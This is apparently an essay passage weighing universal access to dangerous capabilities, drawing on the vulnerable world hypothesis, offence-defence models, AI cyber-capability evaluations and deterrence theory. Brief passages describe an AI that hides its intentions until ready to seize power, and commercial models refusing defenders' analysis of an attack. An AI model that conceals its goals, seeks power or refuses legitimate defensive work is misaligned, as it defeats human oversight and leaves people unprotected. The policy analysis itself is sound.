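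Sotos generalised a 2013 model by J. Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. The model therefore starts with about a thousand attacks a year. Cooper found that extinction took 8,000 years on average. It takes that long because the germs also kill most of the people who might have released the next one.

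### Whether such a capability exists

This arithmetic matters only if some easy way of causing enormous harm is possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to find a capability that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a range, and thinks people's positions on it explain much of their disagreement about catastrophic risk.

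Nielsen argues that an easy recipe for catastrophe could exist even if neither people nor nature has stumbled on it. In billions of years, natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, whereas a person who understands the chemistry can look in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each coated in a thin inert layer. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and their world seems safe. But someone who learned enough chemistry could set the sands alight with a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, and the heat would release more oxygen from the air, so the fire could spread across the planet.

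Nuclear weapons were closer to being easy to build than their history suggests. Nielsen calculates that electricity with as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at ordinary wholesale prices. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor said he knew of a crude design so simple that he didn't want to describe it. The main obstacle is the nuclear material, which is hard to make and which governments control. A single bottleneck can therefore hold back a terrible weapon, but this example doesn't show that a recipe without a bottleneck exists.

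The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology said this was happening through guns, germs, hacking and similar means, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg's index of the lethality of weapons through history rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

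This is good evidence against a steady growth in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, because past trends can give little notice of one. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s because of the invention and mass production of nuclear weapons. A chart that stopped in 1944 would not have predicted this. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the head of the American armed forces' staff and a former physics teacher, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

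Sandberg's point about large support teams may be the most useful for thinking about new technology. If individuals haven't had the worst weapons because one person can't do the work of hundreds, then a tool that does that work removes the protection, even if no one invents a new weapon. Hanson also warned against basing policy on extreme cases. Someone can always counter a scenario in which anyone can build a bomb at home with one in which a world government goes bad and never falls, and it is hard to say which is less likely.

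### Motive and skill

The p in the formula depends on whether an attacker wants the disaster, knows how to cause it and carries the plan through. *Who shapes global risk* gives the example of Eric Harris, one of the two gunmen at Columbine High School in 1999, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind and did not have the means. If one person in a million shares his wish, one in a thousand has the skill, and the two traits are unrelated, about eight people in the world have both. There may be fewer if people with years of scientific training tend to have stable lives and something to lose, but there will be more if some people acquire the skill because they have the wish.

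A critic of Bostrom can therefore fairly point out that murderous people are often incompetent. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a type-1 technology is by definition easy to use. But it does suggest that existing weapons are some way from being type-1 technologies, partly because they require skill. In this example, giving everyone a tool that supplies the skill would raise p from one in a billion to one in a million without changing what anybody wants.

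Bostrom expects little from efforts to change what people want. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. From a million people to everyone alive is roughly four factors of ten, so the number of attackers needed for a given catastrophe varies over the same range. Halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. That gap is about 0.3 wide on a scale of factors of ten, which is roughly 8 per cent of the full range of 4.

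In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković aims to add to Bostrom's framework more than to criticise it. He argues that experiences put people in the residual and could take them out, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed list. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. If so, intensive surveillance meant to catch such people could also create more of them.

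He gives no figure for that fraction, and a fictional character isn't evidence for one. The possibility still matters because Bostrom's calculation takes the residual as given before any remedy is tried. Ćirković concedes that deradicalisation probably won't reduce the residual to zero, but thinks it could delay a catastrophe. If one attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe, any delay would be short unless the residual were already close to zero.

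Ćirković also thinks that even a type-1 attack probably needs some minimum number of people. That would greatly reduce the risk, because conspirators have to find one another, and each recruit might be an informer or lose their nerve. But Bostrom's five-person germ laboratory already allows for a small team, and he notes that both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. People who want the same disaster don't meet at random, so we can't calculate the chance of a five-person plot by multiplying five one-in-a-million chances together.

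### Shared causes and early warnings

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but one attack can inspire others. Bostrom expects that after the first nuclear attack on a city, many more people would think of doing the same. Imitation adds to the total harm, but it makes no difference if the first successful attack is already decisive.

Shared causes of failure matter more. Suppose a widely available weapon design is equally likely to work for everyone who tries it or to have a flaw that makes every attempt fail. If 8,000 attackers try it, the expected number of successes is 4,000, but the chance of at least one is only 50 per cent. The formula that treats attempts as independent would, with the same average, put that chance at practically 100 per cent. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would only shorten the predicted life of a civilisation. This is right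 if some people are more dangerous than others, but uncertainty about a P that everyone shares lengthens it. The claim that catastrophe is practically certain therefore requires confidence that no single obstacle would stop every attacker.

Society might also learn from small attacks before a large one. Sotos leaves this possibility out of his model, along with all other near misses. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview about AI risk, Hanson expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. The easy-nukes story partly supports him. The bombs destroy one city at a time, and Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities the public would support measures as harsh as jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

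He doubts that warnings will always come, or that people will act on them. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it for mass destruction, leaving hours or days to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. But they were rival states, each afraid to disarm first. Governments can agree much more easily to stop a lone attacker they all fear.

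Failed attempts may warn a society before a catastrophe. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an average of 999 will fail before the first success, and a society that noticed even a few of them would know it was in danger. If a capability nearly always works, the first attempt will probably succeed, with no earlier failures to serve as a warning. Failures would also help little if they all came at once. When a technology spreads gradually, the attempts are likely to occur over years, but if billions of people receive it in the same month, the first thousand attempts could come before anyone has worked out how to stop them.

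## The case that it depends on whether defence keeps pace

The conditional view holds that, for most powerful capabilities, universal access is safe where defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. The order in which the two sides get a capability, and how quickly, can matter as much as how many people end up with it. Suppose a town lifts its ban on fireworks. If people fit smoke alarms and sprinklers first, the fireworks will probably cause a few small fires, but if the sprinklers come a year later, the same fireworks could burn down a street.

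Opponents of wide access mostly argue about how many people could attack and how many would want to. Supporters of the conditional view focus on the chance that an attack succeeds, and they need a way to predict whether that chance will rise or fall when attackers and defenders both get better tools.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

Scholars of war often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio often changes when both sides spend more, so an attacker might need more or less than $6 million to beat a defender who spends $2 million. Universal access raises a similar question, because giving everyone a better tool also increases what both sides can do.

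A contest success function, F(A, D), gives the degree of success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success might be measured by the size of the force that breaks through a front. When A and D grow in the same proportion, growth favours offence if F rises and defence if F falls.

A wall along half a border is almost useless because an attacker can go round it, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. In their model of an invasion, small armies leave gaps that an attacker can exploit by concentrating troops at a few points. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. Once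 the defender has nearly that many along the whole border, the attacker can no longer outnumber the defence by much at any point, and the advantage of fighting from behind cover decides the battle.

They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. The attacker wants a zero-day, a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days on average. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

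In a simplified model, a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x. The attacker holds a particular unpatched flaw if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability x(1 − x). The chance that the attacker holds at least one is 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰. This is 61 per cent when x is 0.1 and 94 per cent when x is 0.5, then falls to 39 per cent when x is 0.95 and 9 per cent when x is 0.99. The curve is symmetrical, so tools that raise both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 10 per cent to 90 per cent leave the defender with the same risk as at the start, after a long period of higher risk.

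### What the illustration leaves out

The most important omission is slow patching. The formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but somebody still has to write a repair and users must install it. If defenders repair only nine in ten of the flaws they find before the attacker strikes, then at x = 0.99 the chance that the attacker has a usable flaw is 68 per cent rather than 9 per cent. If they repair half or fewer in time, there is no second stage, and better searching by both sides helps the attacker all the way up to x = 1.

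Some of the other simplifications understate the defenders' chances. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defence, and universal access to one popular model would increase it. They also count everyone who wants a flaw repaired as a single defender, so a discovery by any honest user protects the rest. But the illustration has only one attacker, and it leaves out the flaws that programmers keep adding as they write new code. The defence wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than programmers create them.

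The pattern also requires that defenders can hold any point they fully cover, and that they can cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second requirement. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, ten interceptors fired at ten accurate missiles let through one on average, while a thousand fired at a thousand let through a hundred. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. For this kind of attack, growth on both sides helps the attacker. Drone swarms might be different, since defending drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure. They leave pathogen attacks to future work.

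### Whether the balance ever moves much

This would matter little in practice if new technology hardly affected the balance, and *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that it hardly ever has. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a terrorist can now carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had ever produced by then. Yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. War deaths per head varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013, but Tabarrok sees almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

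Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that, in practice, the same people attack and defend. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security too. A tool that makes attacking easier therefore helps everyone attack, but they all still have to defend themselves. He still expects AI to change society a great deal, but as the industrial revolution did, not by letting small terrorist groups destroy countries.

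The explanation works best for states and worst for the people opponents of wide access worry about. Wei Dai, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that somebody who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease is not also a defender. Another commenter noted that if attack and defence both get faster, but some step in the defence always takes the same time because a human has to do it, the attacker gains an advantage.

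The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replied that war deaths don't measure the balance. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest a long shift towards conquest. Four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely controlled much less than 1 per cent.

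O'Keefe's more important objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many societies, which were not helped when those neighbours later had to defend themselves. He was writing about an AI system that tries to seize power from humanity, and such a system might not need any defence against its own weapons, for example if it made the air unbreathable. But his point about timing also applies to human attackers. Tabarrok's long-run average is roughly the right measure for cumulative harm, but an average over six centuries can hide the worst moment, which is what matters for single-event harm.

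O'Keefe also noted that the deadliest wars have killed a growing share of the world's population. A reader replied that this may only show that wars now involve more countries at once. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's population, but only a tiny share of the world's. O'Keefe accepted the point. The record of war is therefore weak evidence either way on whether one person can do more damage than before.

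### Helping defence arrive first

If the order of arrival matters, it may be possible to change it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, rather than slow technology in general. He calls this "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". His examples include cleaner indoor air, which reduces the spread of all airborne diseases, and more secure software. He prefers defences that people can use without a central authority, since a government that uses mass surveillance to protect people could itself become a danger.

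An air filter is a purely defensive tool because no one can use it to infect anybody. Many other defences can also help attackers, as better programs for finding software flaws do. Such tools can favour the defence if defenders get them first.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on security policy at Georgetown University, made the case for using such head starts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first AI model to reach a new level of ability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Keeping the ability in a few hands would therefore require increasingly strict control over increasingly ordinary computers. Toner thinks this is a bad plan, but she still sees value in the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". A society that expects the capability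 to spread can use this time to prepare.

Under this approach, restricting access gives defenders more time, which justifies the drawbacks only if they use it. A year later, there was a case to judge the approach by.

### What defenders did with a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme, explained that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, which could cause severe harm. Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

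The first partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The delay helped organisations like these strengthen their defences considerably.

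Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, and they had repaired 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by that day and knew of repairs for 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

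The share repaired had risen from about 6 to about 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside firms that check them had reviewed only 6,376, of which 94 per cent were real.

These figures somewhat understate how fast defenders work. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, many reports were recent, and more than half went out without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. But a published repair protects nobody until users install it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding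 flaws. If he is right about that, withholding the model delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos finds the most sophisticated ones and is better at turning a flaw into a working attack.

Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check, report and repair them. The commenter on Tabarrok's essay had worried about this fixed step. Companies that could assign paid staff to their own code moved much faster. Anthropic says they used one of its public models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A volunteer project would therefore benefit more from a shorter delay with money to pay people to write repairs than from a longer delay alone.

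### How long a head start lasts

Closed models can give defenders a head start only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tries to measure that interval by comparing the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The models attempted 70 short tasks, ranging from work that a data analyst with no security background could do to work that needs a specialist with ten years' experience. They also had to attack simulated company networks, which took many steps.

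On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the simulated attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The researchers concluded that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. At advertised prices, a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

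This lag is an average over past models, and AISI warned that it might not hold for the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later that July, it looked as if the jump might take longer to copy. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But it finished the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April.

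By the end of the year, open-weight models had caught up with the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, with an Anthropic model from June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap using a different index.

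So the adaptation buffer for this level of skill lasted roughly half a year. When Moonshot released the weights in November, Anthropic knew of fixes for about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so AISI's results don't show how many real companies an attacker could break into with the new model. They do suggest that six months was enough for Mozilla but not for many volunteer projects.

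Each improvement in the closed models also renews the head start. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The designers had not planted any route into it. Defenders who can use such models will have some months before everyone can, but they will start with repairs still unfinished from the last round.

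### Who the delay falls on

Howard objects that restricting access mainly constrains the people who obey the rules. The same objection applies to delaying access, because determined attackers can steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled the objection mathematically with three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can look for a substitute while the original is restricted. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer maintainers, can do the same, though perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is publicly available. Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a random time with a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

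Releasing the model gives a group something new if the group has not already found a substitute. The probability that it still has none at time t is e^(−λt), where 1/λ is its average wait for one. In Commey's main example, that wait is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone, then after one year immediate release would have added 0.39 of a unit of capability to the sophisticated attackers, 0.50 to the defenders and nearly a whole unit to the opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other way to get that capability.

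The objection therefore holds for spies and large gangs, whom restriction delays less than it delays a small hospital, but not for opportunists, whom it delays most. Which group matters more depends on the harm. The lone fanatic who worries people like Bostrom has no laboratory and no contacts, and so is much closer to an opportunist than to a state agency.

Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access through the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Users can remove safeguards from open weights, but the safeguards can still deter casual misusers. With the main set of numbers, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both do much better than the other two.

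Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimally restricted release in 7 per cent. Commey chose the input ranges and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32 per cent with wider ones. The loss from a catastrophe is also an input, so somebody who thinks that one release could cause an enormous and permanent loss can enter a number large enough to make controlled access the best option. The model therefore can't settle the argument about single-event harm.

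It is more useful on head starts. Early access protects people only if the chosen defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and extending it forever would hardly help. Judging whether a head start is long enough therefore requires knowing both speeds, and Commey notes that nobody has measured either properly.

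Some of the harm to honest users can be avoided without releasing anything to the public. After commercial models refused to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face, the company recommended that defenders keep a vetted model on their own computers for emergencies. Commey suggests that developers could instead offer identified responders an emergency mode with careful records. Either measure would have helped Hugging Face, a well-known company with a security team, but a volunteer with a little-known project would probably not be on a developer's list of identified responders.

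### Waiting for a first small disaster

Alexander opposed OpenAI's plan for openness in 2015, but in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) he calls himself neutral. He had assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms that anyone who obtained them could build on. It turned out to need huge amounts of computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily improve on it. He also values open weights as the only way for users to own an AI outright rather than borrow it on a company's terms.

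Alexander still expects criminals to do serious damage with open models, and he thinks governments will then ban them. But he would wait for that to happen. He argues that the public is much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so campaigning for a ban now would use up a lot of political goodwill and fail. He would act in advance against risks where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late, such as a superintelligent AI that planned to seize power and hid its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking can wait, because a few billion dollars of damage would provoke a response long before the internet collapsed.

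He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, with less confidence. Most people who attempt them are very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of incidents is zero. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects the government to panic at that early stage, when an anthrax attack kills two people instead of one.

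Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that these attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be none between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. As a rough illustration, suppose that serious attempts happen at random once every two years on average and that AI takes one year to get from the first level to the second. The chance of no warning is then about 61 per cent. Alexander thinks AI might also increase the number of attempts, but even if it doubled them, the chance would be about 37 per cent. He replies that hacking alone should alarm people enough. It might, but a government that has just been through a wave of hacking could easily respond with rules that cover only hacking.

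A ban also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. After the first small disaster, a government could stop the next release, but the model involved would stay in circulation, along with any better ones released before the ban took effect. Waiting for a small disaster before imposing a ban is therefore safe only if the models available by then can't be used to cause a large one, even after users have had years to learn how to get more out of them. That is a reasonable assumption for hacking, because victims can repair their systems and defenders can keep patching against a model that no longer improves. For biological attacks, it depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge, which a downloaded model can supply indefinitely, and how much in materials and laboratory skill.

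## When the fear of retaliation prevents attack

Deterrence by punishment depends on how an attacker's gain compares with the expected loss from punishment. Suppose an attack would gain someone b, and that with probability q somebody identifies and punishes the attacker, who then loses c. The attacker expects to come out ahead when b is greater than q × c.

Suppose a fraud gains the offender $1,000 and carries a penalty as bad for them as losing $100,000. If the police catch one offender in twenty, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the fraud isn't worth committing. If offenders can hide behind false names and the police catch only one in a thousand, the expected penalty is $100 and the fraud pays well, even though the penalty is a hundred times the gain. To deter it, the government would have to raise the penalty above $1 million, and few people have that much to lose. No penalty is large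 enough to deter someone who accepts ruin, like the members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Punishing the wrong people also weakens deterrence. If an innocent person faces punishment with probability r, attacking only raises the risk from r to q, so an attack is worthwhile when b is greater than (q − r) × c. Suppose the police still punish one fraudster in twenty, but frame so many innocent people that r is 4.5 per cent. Committing the fraud then adds only $500 to the expected penalty, so the fraud is profitable again. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the same difference in its model of cyberattacks.

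### Two players who fear each other

Fear can also cause attacks, as Hobbes warned. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into a fight that neither wanted. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) introduces the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each might shoot first for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

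The table gives illustrative losses for one player in two versions of this situation. In one, a first strike disarms the victim. In the other, called survivable retaliation, the victim can still strike back.

| Outcome for the player | First strike disarms the victim | Retaliation survives |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Strikes a rival who is waiting | 2 | 90 |
| Both attack | 50 | 98 |
| Waits and is struck | 100 | 100 |
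| Should strike if the chance of being attacked is above | 4% | 98% |

Let p be the chance that the other player attacks. A player who waits loses 100p on average. If a first strike disarms the victim, a player who strikes loses 2(1 − p) + 50p on average, which is less than 100p once p passes 2/52, or about 4 per cent. If the victim can still retaliate, the average loss from striking is 90(1 − p) + 98p, and the threshold rises to 90/92, or about 98 per cent. Schelling's general rule is that a player should strike when the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from attacking someone who would have waited, divided by the extra loss from waiting rather than striking when the other player attacks.

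A player who waits and is struck loses 100 in both versions. The only difference is whether the victim can hit back, and this moves the threshold from 4 to 98 per cent. Schelling made the same point about the revolver of the Old West. It let either man kill the other but didn't ensure that both would die, so the survivor could explain, "He was about to kill me in self-defense." Schelling called a weapon profoundly defensive if it can hurt only people and can't destroy the other side's weapons, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first.

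Few private individuals could retaliate after a serious attack, since a single bullet can stop them. Police and courts ordinarily retaliate on their behalf, and can still do so if the victim dies.

Schelling found that fear doesn't compound between players who calculate, although he had expected it to grow as each worried about the other's worry. Suppose a first strike disarms the victim, and both players know that each has a 3 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. Both wait, and the chance of a fight is about 6 per cent. If one player's chance of a mistake rises to 5 per cent, the other should strike first. The accident-prone player can work this out and should strike too, so a fight becomes certain. If the victim could still retaliate after a first strike, the same rise would change neither player's decision.

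### When more weapons help and when they hurt

Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct war between the superpowers, and many blame semi-automatic rifles for prolonging civil wars in Africa. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) tried to explain how both could be true. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. A group might attack for gain (the predatory motive) or to avoid being caught unprepared (the pre-emptive motive).

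If both groups know exactly what peace is worth to each other, only the predatory motive matters. Adding weapons equally on both sides then always helps keep the peace, because it makes war more destructive even for the attacker. The result changes if each group has its own slightly different estimate of what peace is worth. Each then has to allow for the other misjudging the situation, so the pre-emptive motive matters even when the estimates are almost perfect. With equally armed groups, peace lasts only if a group loses more by striking a peaceful rival instead of keeping the peace than by waiting instead of striking when the rival attacks. In the two-player game, this means the threshold for striking has to be above 50 per cent.

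The illustrative costs below show how equal increases in arms can first break a peace and then restore it.

| Weapons on both sides | Strike first | Both attack | Struck while waiting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 20 | 30 | 45 | 57% |
| Rifles | 25 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Bombs that ruin everyone | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 99% |

Each step from spears to rifles to bombs makes every outcome except peace worse. But the change from spears to rifles adds only 5 to the loss from striking first and 55 to the loss from being struck while waiting, which makes pre-emption more attractive. The bombs make striking first disastrous too. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also found that greater losses from conflict can make conflict either more or less likely.

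Chassang and Padró i Miquel get their result for bombs by assuming that once weapons are destructive enough, it hardly matters who attacked first. If a first strike could destroy the other side's bombs, it would matter a great deal, and the bombs could be as destabilising as the rifles. The model therefore doesn't show that a capability becomes safe just because it is destructive enough.

The model's results on inequality weaken the case for arming everyone equally. If one group is much stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group has little to gain by launching one. Peace can then last where equally armed groups would fight. But the weaker group still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable, so the results don't support a complete monopoly of force.

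Defensive weapons can also weaken deterrence. In a simpler model, Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that when only one country acquires them, peace becomes harder to keep, because its rival can no longer retaliate as effectively. This complicates the idea that defence should arrive first, since a defence that only one side has may free that side to attack. Repairing a flaw in everyone's software, by contrast, protects everyone.

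### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) studied how states that want only safety can end up threatening one another. This happens because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A person can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also seize German trade and colonies.

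Jervis thought the security dilemma is worst when being caught off guard is fatal. States can usually survive a betrayal or a lost battle, so they can wait and see what a rival does. Individuals are much easier to kill and have less time to judge whether a stranger is dangerous. His example is a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who appears to be holding a weapon. He thought the dilemma could explain many shootings of innocent people, though racism might also play a part. If universal access gives everyone a weapon that kills at once, more encounters will be like the officer's.

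The security dilemma eases when a state can buy weapons that are useful for defence but not for attack, and when defence is easier than attack. Jervis separates two meanings of the offence-defence balance. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the weapons already in hand, it is better to strike first or absorb the first blow, which mostly affects crises. Even if a capability costs little to defend against in the long run, striking first with it can still be an advantage in a crisis.

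Like Schelling, Jervis used the example of the pistol in the American West, but he called it a "great equalizer" and compared it to fortifications, which let weak states hold off strong ones. Both descriptions can be right, because a pistol narrows the gap between a weak person and a strong one and also gives an advantage to whoever draws first. Advocates of wide access usually emphasise the equality, but equals can be dangerous to each other when there is an advantage in striking first.

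In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. It tempts aggressors, rewards surprise, and makes governments more secretive, quicker to break agreements and more inclined to confront rivals with moves already made. Small changes in strength also matter more. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, a state that outnumbers its neighbour two to one still can't conquer it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, the larger state can conquer the smaller, and reversing the two-to-one ratio reverses which state is in danger.

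Van Evera also reports an objection from the political scientist James Fearon that easy conquest should make states more careful to avoid war, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but found very few policymakers who had reasoned that way.

### Why the middle may be worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that the harm does not keep growing as attack becomes easier. In their model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. A strong advantage for defence is best, because a little spending keeps the peace. As attack becomes easier, each state has to spend more on deterrence, until a decisive war looks better than paying to keep the peace. Their example is Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1 per cent of national output in 1933 to 20 per cent by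 1938. Hitler wanted conquest anyway, but the expense made war harder to avoid.

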